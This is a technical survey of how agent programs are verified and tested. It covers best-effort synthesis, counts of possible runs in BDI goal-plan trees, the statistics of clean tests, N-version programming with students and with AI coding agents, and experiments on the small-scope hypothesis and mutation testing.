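In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin instead compare strategies with one another. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. Opening the left door and opening the right door are both best-effort, since each succeeds in a case where the other fails, but opening neither door is not. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if some strategy is certain to succeed, every best-effort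 strategy is too.

The waste robot does not meet this standard if its initial records may be wrong. A version that erased all its records at the start would clean the floor from every starting state with a bin, including those where the original fails. However, it would make some extra trips to squares whose records were already correct.

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) also notes that if the environment makes a goal achievable along the way, a best-effort strategy will achieve it. If somebody brought a bin to a floor without one, the robot would have to use it. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) applies the idea of best effort to several agents in a business process, where each agent's best effort depends on the strategies available to the others.

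Another approach is closer to Winikoff's formula. *Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) calls a sequence of inputs hopeful if some sequence of outputs would satisfy the specification ψ, and requires the system to satisfy ψ on every hopeful sequence. This requirement is written (∃O.ψ) → ψ, where O stands for the outputs. One of the paper's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in a building where the environment controls the doors. A fair measure of the robot's performance depends on both how many rooms were open and how many it cleaned.

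The two-door example shows the same difficulty with this requirement. The outputs that make an input hopeful may depend on the whole input sequence, including parts the system has not yet seen. If the prize's position becomes known only after the choice, every input is hopeful, but no system can meet the requirement.

Such requirements do not make synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification, any harder in the worst case. Almagor and Kupferman, like Aminof and colleagues, show that their version has the same complexity as ordinary synthesis, which can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Because ordinary synthesis is already very slow in the worst case, and checking an existing program is a different problem, these results do not settle whether Winikoff was right to expect the fuller specifications to be harder to verify.

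### Success reasonably soon

The proof shows that the robot will finish, but not when. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that ordinary linear temporal logic cannot require a limit on the delay. The extension Prompt-LTL adds a "prompt-eventually" operator, which requires a single limit to hold for every run. A single limit is crude for a cleaning robot, because a floor full of rubbish takes much longer to clean than an empty one. Winikoff's limit of N times the lowest possible cost avoids this problem because it varies with the floor.

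Winikoff measured how far the robot travelled but did not test it against this requirement. The measurements covered 57,344 starting states on the 2 × 2 grid, all with at least one bin and every record set to ⊥. Distance is the number of squares moved horizontally plus the number moved vertically. Winikoff also tried two improvements: letting the robot keep collecting until it is full, and sending it to the nearest suitable square instead of a random one.

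| Version | Mean distance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Basic program | 6.18 | 26 |
| Collects until full | 6.23 | 26 |
| Goes to the nearest square | 5.35 | 26 |
| Both improvements | 5.25 | 26 |

The minimum distance was always 3, since the robot has to inspect all four squares. With the basic program, the robot travelled 10 or less from about 93 percent of the starting states, and 17 or less from about 99 percent. Only four starting states led to a distance of 26, so a modest number of random tests would probably miss them.

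The proof could have supplied a limit on the total distance without any runs. On this grid, M starts at no more than 4/2 + 4 × 4 = 18, and every action except moving lowers it by at least ½. The robot therefore makes at most 36 moves and performs at most 36 other actions. No move is longer than 2, so the distance cannot exceed 72. The enumeration gives a much lower limit, but the calculation from M also works for larger grids.

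The proof needs changes for the robot that collects until it is full. This version replaces h = 0 with h < c in plans 1c and 2, so two plans sometimes apply at once. A robot with a partial load could leave a bin under plan 1c to fetch more rubbish, return under plan 3 without picking it up, and repeat this forever. Trying the plans in the order of the table prevents this, but the proof then has to include that order.

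Winikoff observes that the longest distances were about 3.8 to 4.95 times the average, counting a second set of runs on a 3 × 2 grid. This shows how much the work varies between floors, but not whether the robot is efficient. The distance of 26 arises when the robot can carry one unit, there is one bin, and each of the other three squares has three units. The robot starts in the corner opposite the bin, already carrying a unit. It travels 2 to deliver that unit, then makes three round trips to each of the other squares:

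2 + 3 × (2 + 2 + 4) = 26

In the program's longest runs, even a robot with perfect knowledge of the floor would have to travel just as far, so neither improvement reduces the maximum. To find the factor N, one would have to compute the shortest possible distance for each starting state and compare it with the distance the robot actually travels.

An empty floor causes a different problem. If the goal is only that the floor be clean, as Winikoff recommends, the best solution is to do nothing, which takes a distance of 0. The robot still travels a distance of at least 3 to find out that the floor is clean, and this exceeds 0 × N for any N.

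Research on robots that explore unknown grids avoids this by comparing the robot's path with the shortest tour that visits every square. *Exploring Grid Polygons Online* (2010) shows that a simple search, which goes as far as it can and then backtracks, explores C squares and returns in 2C − 2 steps. Even with a map, the tour takes at least C steps, so the search is never more than twice as long. When the grid may contain obstacles, no strategy can guarantee a factor below two.

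Such factors can be hard to establish. Brock, Brückmann and colleagues (2024) returned to the case without obstacles in *Simple grid polygon online exploration revisited* because two publications contradicted each other. One presented a strategy with a factor of 7/6 (about 1.167), and the other a proof that no strategy could achieve a factor below 20/17 (about 1.176).

Winikoff's figures for the 3 × 2 grid also seem to contain a mistake. Winikoff reports a maximum distance of 56 over 917,504 starting states. Six squares should allow six starting positions and six possible numbers of bins, making 4⁶ × 14 × 6 × 6 = 2,064,384 states. The reported total equals 4⁶ × 14 × 4 × 4, which suggests that the program generating the states still used the limits for four squares.

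The missing states include the worst one. Suppose that the only bin is in a corner, the robot can carry one unit, and every other square has three units. The round trips add up to 54. A robot that starts in the opposite corner already carrying a unit travels another 3 to deliver it, for a total of 57. An enumeration can guarantee a maximum only if the program that generates its cases is correct, and here counting the cases would have revealed the problem.

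## Calculations of what tests cover and how much confidence they give

Unlike the waste robot, most BDI agents try another plan when one fails. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates how many different runs this makes possible.

### Counting the runs of an agent program

The calculation treats the program as a goal-plan tree. The root is a goal, each goal's children are the plans that could achieve it, and each plan's children are its sub-goals. A goal succeeds if any one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all its sub-goals and actions succeed. A run is the sequence of actions that the agent attempts, including the ones that fail.

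To get exact formulas, Winikoff and Cranefield assume a regular tree. Every goal has j plans, and every plan has k sub-goals, except the bottom plans, which have none. There are ℓ actions before, between and after the sub-goals, and a bottom plan consists of ℓ actions. The depth d is the number of layers of goals. The symbol g_d stands for a goal at the top of d layers, and p_d stands for a plan with d layers of goals below it, so the plans for g_d are of type p_(d−1). The number of successful runs is s, and the number of failed runs is f.

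A bottom plan has s(p₀) = 1 and f(p₀) = ℓ, since any of its actions may be the one that fails. For the plans above it,

s(p_d) = s(g_d)^k

f(p_d) = ℓ + (f(g_d) + ℓ·s(g_d)) × (1 + s(g_d) + … + s(g_d)^(k−1))

The second formula adds up the ways a plan can fail at each step. For example, a plan might have two sub-goals and ℓ = 1, with s ways to achieve each sub-goal and f ways to fail it. The first action can fail in one way and the first sub-goal in f ways. The middle action can fail after any of the s ways of achieving the first sub-goal, which adds s failures. The second sub-goal adds s × f failures, and the last action adds s².

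If the agent gives up on a goal as soon as one plan fails, then s(g_d) = j·s(p_(d−1)) and f(g_d) = j·f(p_(d−1)). If it goes on to try the other plans, each once and in any order, the formulas become

s(g_d) = Σ [j!/(j − i)!] · f(p_(d−1))^(i−1) · s(p_(d−1)), for i from 1 to j

f(g_d) = j! · f(p_(d−1))^j

Here i is the number of plans the agent tries, the last of which succeeds. With two plans, the sum is 2·s(p)·(1 + f(p)). The agent tries one of the two plans first. Either that plan succeeds, or it fails in one of f(p) ways and the other plan then succeeds.

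For a tree with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan, three layers of goals and ℓ = 1, the numbers grow like this:

| | Successful, no retrying | Failed, no retrying | Successful, with retrying | Failed, with retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| p₁ | 4 | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| g₂ | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| p₂ | 64 | 307 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| g₃ | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | 18,236,584,323,602 |

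This small program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures uses only 13 of the actions. Retrying raises the number of successful runs from 128 to over six trillion, because any way of failing at one plan can be followed by any way of succeeding at the next. At the speed of the waste robot's enumeration, about 13,600 runs per second, trying every run once would take about 57 years. Giving the top goal a third plan would multiply the number of successful runs by about nine million.

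These figures cover one agent pursuing one goal, with its sub-goals in sequence. Interleaving several intentions would add more runs. The formulas also count a run as successful if the agent achieves its goal, even if it behaves incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. A tester would have to judge the failed runs too, since giving up is sometimes the right thing to do.

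The formulas describe an abstract model, so Winikoff and Cranefield compared it with a real BDI platform, JACK. They wrote two tiny JACK programs and forced the platform through every choice of plan and every combination of action failures. The smaller program produced 6 runs and the larger 162, exactly the runs in the model. This is a good example of comparing code and model with the coverage held constant, and it checks each run rather than only the types of error. It gives little evidence about interleaving, which neither program used.

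Real plan libraries are not regular, so the authors also examined a published diagram of a BDI system that managed business processes at Daimler, and counted 57 goals in it. Without retrying, the Daimler tree has 294,912 successful runs. This is fewer than the regular tree above has, although the Daimler tree has more goals, because the agent has a choice of plans only at the bottom. With retrying, the Daimler tree has about 9.7 × 10¹¹ successful runs if each bottom plan has one action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each has four. Daimler's developers used ten test scenarios, and said that finding plan conditions that worked in all of them was one of their big challenges.

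Ordinary programs can also have large numbers of paths. One without loops has the most paths for its size if it makes a series of three-way choices, with one statement for each option. This gives 3^(m/3) paths for m statements, when m is a multiple of three. With 62 statements the maximum is 6,973,568,802, and the agent program with 62 actions has about 3,500 times as many. Most ordinary programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Among all 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, the average number of paths is 4.4 and the maximum is 12. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, though, because a BDI language supplies the retrying automatically, while in an ordinary language the programmer would have to write it out, which would make the program longer.

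### Why neither paths nor branches are a good target

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude from these numbers that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. Their conclusion depends on requiring tests to follow every path through the program. Branch coverage, a weaker standard, requires only that every branch be taken in at least one test. For the tree with more than 24 trillion runs, Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated that 141 tests would be enough to meet this standard, up from 78 in Winikoff (2016), *How Testable are BDI Agents?*. A developer could run either number of tests in an afternoon.

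Retrying accounts for nearly all the paths but makes little difference to the number of tests needed for branch coverage. The gap between agents and ordinary programs is also narrower for branch coverage. An ordinary program with 62 statements needs at most 62 tests, or 122 if a realistic proportion of its statements, about one in a hundred, handle exceptions. The result reverses for one of the larger trees, where the agent program needs 1,585 tests and an ordinary program of the same size could need 6,940.

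Branch coverage can miss faults that depend on a combination of choices. Suppose the shopping agent can walk or take a taxi, and can then pay by card or in cash. Two tests cover every branch if the agent takes a taxi and pays by card in one, and walks and pays in cash in the other. But neither test would reveal that the taxi fare can use up the cash. Winikoff and Cranefield chose to count paths because what an agent has already done, including its failed attempts, can affect whether the next plan works.

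Full path coverage requires too many tests, because many paths differ in ways that do not matter, such as the order in which the agent tried two harmless alternatives. It can also leave errors undetected. A Java method that adds two integers has a single path, so one test achieves full path and branch coverage, although the method gives the wrong sum for a quarter of its possible inputs.

A count of paths also doesn't reflect how likely each one is. Winikoff and Cranefield provide formulas for this too. If each action fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and an untried plan is always applicable, the agent in the table would fail to achieve its top goal about 49 percent of the time without retrying and about 3 percent with retrying. A run would have a 51 percent chance (0.95¹³) of involving no failed action, so 128 of the 24 trillion possible runs would make up more than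 half of what the agent does. The rest would be spread over trillions of runs, most of them extremely rare, including all the runs that depend on recovering from a failure.

Even assuming a limit on failures, there are too many paths to test them all. A tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and three layers of goals still has about 10⁴⁸ successful runs if at most a tenth of the actions in a run may fail.

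### What a set of clean tests shows

Testers can't follow every path, but they can estimate how often the program goes wrong. Suppose an error shows up in a fraction p of runs, and the tester picks n runs at random, independently of one another. The chance that all of them miss the error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each random test has a probability p = 0.003 of revealing an error, 100 tests miss it about 74 percent of the time and 1,000 tests about 5 percent. If two types of error in Winikoff's waste robot were about this rare, it is unsurprising that 100 random tests missed them and 1,000 found them.

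The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when every test passes. Set the chance of missing the error to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean tests, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails in no more than about 3 runs in 1,000. If it failed more often, the chance of getting 1,000 clean tests would be less than one in twenty. For 99 percent confidence, the limit on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 4.6/n.

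A 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 3/n is a slightly different claim, because it also depends on what the developer believed before testing. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) mentions a standard calculation that starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that assumption, it takes 4,602 clean tests to reach a 99 percent probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The formula above gives 4,603, so the difference in interpretation hardly changes the number of tests in this case.

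These formulas do not depend on the number of paths, so a thousand clean tests give the same limit for a program with 128 possible runs as for one with 24 trillion. Winikoff and Cranefield's count therefore shows that tests cannot rule out every fault, but it does not prevent tests from supporting a claim about how often the program fails. That may be enough for a factory scheduler.

The limit applies only to runs chosen in the same way as the tests. If false records are more common on a real floor than in the waste robot's random tests, the failure rate will be higher, and running more tests with the old settings will not reveal it. The limit also holds only if the tester recognises failures when they happen.

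Finding rare cases by random testing can take nearly as many tests as checking every state. In the robot's distance measurements, only 4 of the 57,344 starting states produced the longest journey. A thousand random tests would miss all four about 93 percent of the time. A tester would need about 43,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one, so it would make more sense to run all 57,344.

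The most dangerous systems must have failure rates so low that the number of tests needed to demonstrate them is impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software. The 3/n rule requires three billion clean tests to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion runs. The simulated waste robot could run these in about 61 hours. At one second per test, a physical system would take 95 years, so its developers would have to rely on a simulator and on an argument that the simulator is realistic.

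### Adding a proof to the tests

If tests alone cannot give enough confidence, a developer can add a proof. Safety engineers call this a two-legged argument and hope that one leg will still support the claim if the other is flawed. Littlewood and Wright calculated how much confidence the second leg adds.

Littlewood and Wright examine an argument with two legs for the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. One leg is a set of tests that showed no failures according to an oracle, meaning a way of telling whether each result is right. The other is a successful verification of the system against its specification. The specification and the oracle may both be wrong, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely, because people often derive both from the same understanding of the problem. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume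 that a system always passes verification if the specification is wrong and always passes the tests if the oracle is wrong. They then use probability theory to update an expert's beliefs after both legs have succeeded.

The table shows the remaining probability that the claim is false after 4,602 clean tests, a successful verification, or both.

| Initial beliefs | Verification only | Tests only | Both |
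|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and oracle each 80% likely to be right; errors tend to coincide | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Specification 65% and oracle 50% likely to be right; errors tend not to coincide | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| The same percentages, but errors tend to coincide | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

The first two rows are Littlewood and Wright's examples, though the second also assumes a more reliable verification process. They present the second as a case where adding a leg cuts doubt by almost two thirds. But in that example, the expert thinks the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71 percent) than when it is right (38 percent), which is the opposite of what Littlewood and Wright expect in practice. They give the covariance, a measure of how much the correctness of the two varies together, as 0.075, but the probabilities they list make it −0.075. The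 third row applies their formula to the same example with the sign of the covariance reversed. The combined doubt doubles to 0.091, and adding the second leg removes only about a quarter to a third of the doubt left by either leg alone.

If the two legs failed independently, multiplying their doubts would give a combined doubt of about 0.014 (0.12 × 0.12). Even the favourable example leaves three times that much doubt.

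Adding a successful proof to test results can even reduce confidence. In another example, the expert starts 80 percent confident in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone would raise it to 99.96 percent. Both together would raise it to only 96.7 percent.

This happens because the expert is nearly sure that the specification is right but thinks there is less than a 1 percent chance that the program is perfect. An imperfect program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, while any program would pass against a wrong one. When the program passes, the expert's probability that the specification is wrong therefore rises from 0.03 percent to 3.7 percent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and tests that found no failures are then very little evidence that the program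 is correct.

Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in this example may be unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would ever be in this position. Still, anyone who has been surprised by a proof that succeeded on the first attempt will recognize the reasoning. The property may have been too weak, or the model may have left out the difficult part. In their model, however, adding clean tests to a successful verification never lowers confidence in the claim that the system never fails at all.

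The numbers that go into such a calculation are themselves judgements. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some uncertainty is inevitable and that expert judgement will continue to play an important part. Suppose someone has a doubt of 0.045 about the claim that a program's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the program fails every time if the claim is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then about 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.001, or 4.6 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

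### Mistakes that separate programs share

Comparing code with a model also relies on the two not sharing mistakes, which is doubtful when one person writes both. In the best-known experiment on the question, even programs written by different people often failed on the same inputs.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the answer. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random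 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

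Some pairs were much worse than this average suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3, but the Californian program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginian one did. Comparing the two programs' answers would have revealed those failures only where the wrong answers differed.

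Comparing code with a model is likely to catch a slip, because whoever wrote the model is unlikely to have made the same one. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the problem, since whoever wrote the model may share it. Knight and Leveson describe two slips that did not cause programs to fail together. One programmer forgot to set a function's result in one case, and another used the wrong index for an array. The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

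One advantage of a model over a second program is that it may leave out the machine's arithmetic, in which case it cannot repeat the cosine mistake in the same form. But someone writing a model could forget the 180-degree case just as easily as someone writing code.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper acknowledged that the experiment used one problem and fairly short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it never works.

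Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the same specification, with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

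Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. This suggests that writing the model in a different language from the code may not be enough to keep their mistakes separate, although none of these programs was an abstract model.

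Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one poor program, which had failed 10,469 times. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures at all. The rest had up to 419, because two programs with the same mistake can outvote a third that is correct.

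## Experiments and theorems on how small a bounded search can be

Winikoff justifies small bounds on the grounds that many errors show up in small cases, an idea usually called the small-scope hypothesis. Researchers have tested it by planting faults in programs and counting how many an exhaustive search of small cases finds. For some kinds of system, they have also proved that a particular bound is enough.

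### Planted faults in data structures

*An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, reports a fuller version of the work in a 2002 draft by Alexandr Andoni and colleagues, *Evaluating the "Small Scope Hypothesis"*. The researchers planted faults by mutation in ten Java data structures, including search trees, heaps and linked lists. A tool made altered copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing < with <= or one variable with another. A test catches a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original program's. The tool made between 205 and 297 mutants of each data structure, 2,595 in all.

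Another tool, Korat, generates every valid input within a scope. For a search tree, scope s means at most s nodes and s possible values. At scope 3 there are 1,769,472 ways to fill in the tree's fields, but these produce only 15 distinct valid trees. Korat finds them without trying most of the other combinations. The tests then add or remove each of the three values on each tree, which makes 90 inputs.

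| Scope of the search tree | Inputs | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 69.9% |
| 3 | 90 | 79.8% |
| 6 | 8,772 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |

Across all ten data structures, the tests caught about 95 percent of the mutants at scopes of 5 to 7. Generating the inputs took less than two minutes in every case, on a computer from the early 2000s. The amount of computation grows quickly with scope. For one structure, which tracks disjoint sets, going from scope 4 to scope 5 raised the number of inputs from 18,280 to 1,246,380 but caught no additional mutants.

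One of the search-tree mutants shows why some faults need a larger case. When the program removes a value, a loop may have to walk down a branch of the tree. The mutant starts each step from the top of the branch. This makes no difference if the loop runs only once, and it never runs more than once in a tree of up to four nodes. With five nodes it can run twice, and the mutant then loops forever. Trees of up to four nodes already exercise every statement and branch in the removal method's code, so a developer who stopped at full branch coverage would have missed the fault.

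The uncaught 5 percent is harder to interpret, because some mutants are equivalent to the original. Their changes have no effect on the results, so no test could catch them. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the surviving mutants of the Fibonacci heap and found that all of those were equivalent. For a balanced tree from the Java library, they could not be sure about every survivor they inspected, so they ran the tests at scope 8 and took the mutants' survival as a further sign that they were equivalent.

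This last inference is circular, because it relies on the small-scope hypothesis to interpret an experiment about that hypothesis. Suppose a mutation put the overflow bug back into a corrected binary search, where it has no effect until an array has about a billion elements. Anyone who judged the mutant by its behaviour on small arrays would call it equivalent and discard it, although it is the kind of fault that counts against the hypothesis. Also, for five of the ten data structures, the tests were still catching new mutants at the largest scope in the main results.

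### A threshold that is easy to miss

Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the experiment with a very different kind of program, the answer-set program. This is a list of logical rules that describe a problem, and a solver computes the solutions. For colouring a map, the rules might state that every country has one colour and that neighbours have different colours. The scope is the number of different names that may appear in an input, such as those of countries and colours. The experiment used 20 problems from a solver competition, with up to 300 mutants of each.

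Small scopes again caught most of the mutants, but the proportion often jumped suddenly:

| Problem | Mutants caught as the scope grows |
|---|---|
| Reachability in a graph | 25% at 1, 96% at 2, 100% at 3 |
| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Solitaire | 4% at 4, 96% at 6, 97% at 8 |
| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |

Raising a bound until nothing new turns up is a risky way to choose it. Winikoff used this check on the waste robot, comparing a 2 × 2 grid with a 2 × 4 one. On the labyrinth, a developer who compared scopes 6 and 7 would see almost no change and might stop there, with 93 percent of the mutants uncaught.

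Oetsch and colleagues offer a better starting point, which is the number of names already in the program plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. The programs in the experiment needed a scope larger than this, but never by more than a few names. Counting variables makes sense because a rule with four variables may need four different objects before it can go wrong. There is no equally simple count for a BDI agent, though the number of beliefs in a plan's context might serve as a rough guide.

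Even a small scope can include a very large number of cases. The labyrinth has at least 4.7 × 10²¹ inputs at scope 8. Oetsch and colleagues could cover them all because they used a solver to compare each mutant with the original, instead of running the inputs one by one. A developer who has to run ordinary code on each starting state could not cover that many.

They also proved that no procedure can always determine whether a given scope is enough, even for programs with very simple rules. The proof relies on Oded Shmueli's 1987 result that no method can decide, for all such programs, whether two of them always give the same answers. A procedure for judging scopes would make this decidable. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, one could compare two programs P and Q on all inputs of scope n, then use the procedure to check whether agreement at that scope guarantees agreement everywhere. If P and Q differ,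 the comparison eventually finds an input on which they differ. If they are the same, the procedure eventually confirms that the scope is enough.

The proof does not rule out guarantees for narrower classes of program, and Oetsch and colleagues conjectured that one exists for programs without circular dependencies among their rules. Both mutation experiments also used the original program to supply the right answers, which a developer normally doesn't have. More recent experiments on answer-set programs used more practical ways of judging the results. Tests within small scopes still found a high proportion of the errors, but the proportion varied with the program.

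### Random search

If most faults are easy to reach, finding them may not require exhaustive search. Model checkers such as SPIN record the states they have visited so that they can eventually cover every state. A random search starts at the initial state, repeatedly picks a possible next step at random, and checks for violations. It uses very little memory but cannot determine whether it has covered every state.

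Gao, Heimdahl and colleagues (2006), in *On the Distribution of Property Violations in Formal Models*, tried random search on a production-sized model of the logic that switches an aircraft's flight guidance system between modes. The search found the vast majority of the property violations quickly, but a few took much longer to find. According to Menzies and Cukic in *Intelligent Testing can be Very Lazy*, studies have repeatedly shown that a few random searches often yield as much information as more thorough methods.

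To compare the two approaches, Marinov and colleagues picked as many random inputs from the largest scope as the next smaller scope contained in total, and counted how many mutants the random set and the full smaller scope each caught. The random set did worse for five data structures, equally well for three and better for two. They conclude that testing every small case can be more effective than random testing with somewhat larger ones, but the sizes of the differences give this conclusion little support. The random set was never more than one percentage point behind, and it was about five points ahead for the Fibonacci heap and two for the other structure where it did better.

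Sharma, Gligoric and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Container Classes*, also found random testing about as effective as a leading systematic method for lists, sets and similar structures. They questioned whether these structures are a good benchmark for advanced methods. The same doubt applies equally to the small-scope experiments, because almost any method looks good on a program whose faults are easy to find.

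Random testing does much worse on other programs. In *Random vs. Structure-Based Testing of Answer-Set Programs*, Janhunen, Niemelä and colleagues found it quite ineffective for some problems, where tests based on the structure of the rules caught faults more consistently. A random input may hardly ever satisfy the conditions for a particular rule to apply, and an agent's plan whose context is hard to satisfy would cause the same difficulty.

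Faults can remain even after a long run of random tests finds nothing new. In *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012) ran large numbers of random tests on library code and looked for a formula for how the number of faults found grows. The best fit was a power of the logarithm of the number of tests, which means that new faults become rarer but do not stop appearing. If the power were 1, a tester who found ten faults in a thousand tests would need about a million tests to find twenty.

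### How planted faults differ from real ones

Researchers plant faults because they then know how many there are. Planted faults can also be used to estimate the number of real ones. Suppose a developer plants 50 faults, and the tests find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the tests also found four-fifths of the real faults, so the program had 25 and five remain. If real faults are harder to find, more than five remain. Real faults that have survived earlier testing probably are harder to find, because that testing removed the easy ones.

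Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so that small changes to a program resemble their mistakes. It also assumes that tests good enough to catch simple faults will catch most complicated ones, which is known as the coupling effect. Studies of ordinary software give both assumptions some support, since tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. But some real faults do not resemble any standard mutation. For example, a programmer who forgets that the floor might have no bins leaves out the code for that case, and changing an operator or a variable elsewhere cannot reproduce the omission.

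Mutation also cannot reveal a misunderstanding in the original program, because the experiment treats that program's results as correct. It counts a mutant as faulty even if the mutation repairs the program. The waste robot's trust in false records would therefore have passed as correct behaviour.

Agent languages need their own mutations because programmers make different mistakes in them. In GOAL, a language for agents with beliefs and goals, a programmer could check the agent's beliefs instead of its goals. Savarimuthu and Winikoff (2013), in *Mutation Operators for the GOAL Agent Language*, derived a set of mutations from the structure of the language, using bugs in undergraduates' assignments as a guide. They also used the assignments to examine how far the two assumptions behind mutation testing hold for GOAL programs. Experienced developers may make different mistakes from students.

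Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2016), in *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs*, started from an existing classification of the ways agent programs fail, rather than from changes to the code. They designed a small language for writing tests, with operators for time such as "always" and "eventually", and showed that it could express a test for every type of failure in the classification. They also provided templates for the tests, and tried these on existing agent programs to see how well they detected failures and how much effort they took. Such tests are needed whether a search is random or limited to small scopes, because it can detect a failure only if someone has specified what counts as one.

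Real software provides more direct evidence that small cases contain real errors. The Dutch government commissioned an internet voting system called KOA, described in *The KOA Remote Voting System* (Kiniry, Morkan and colleagues, 2007), and a university research group wrote a separate program to count the votes. Dennis, Yessenov and Jackson (2008) examined this program in *Bounded verification of voting software*. They limited the number of objects in memory and how often each loop could repeat. Their tool then translated the code and its specification into logic and searched for any run within those limits that broke the specification.

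The search found bugs in the code and mistakes in the specification that an earlier analysis with another automated checker had missed. The tool translated the Java code directly, so nobody had to write a separate model that might omit the same details. These errors were real rather than planted, so nobody knows how many others lay outside the search's limits. The same is true of one of Marinov and colleagues' ten structures, which helps computers on a network find services. Exhaustive testing had found real bugs in it, and their experiment used the corrected version.

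### Trillions of paths and faults that are easy to hit

These results are compatible with Winikoff and Cranefield's calculation, in which an agent program with only 62 actions had more than 24 trillion possible runs. They are compatible because a fault usually affects a large share of the runs, however many there are.

Suppose that one of the 32 bottom plans in that program contains a mistake that shows up whenever the agent uses the plan. There are three layers of goals, with two plans for each goal. If the agent chooses between plans at random and no action fails, it uses the faulty plan in one run out of eight:

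½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

The chance that n random tests all miss the mistake is (⅞)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 23 tests. Adding layers of sub-goals to every goal would increase the number of paths enormously, but each layer would only halve the chance that a random test uses a particular plan at the bottom.

A fault that depends on a combination of events is much harder to trigger. If it appears only when three particular actions all fail in the same run, and each fails 5 percent of the time, its probability is at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A tester would need about 24,000 random runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With five such actions, the tester would need nearly ten million runs. The tester can shorten the search by making actions fail more often than they would in use, but the results no longer measure how often the program will fail in use.

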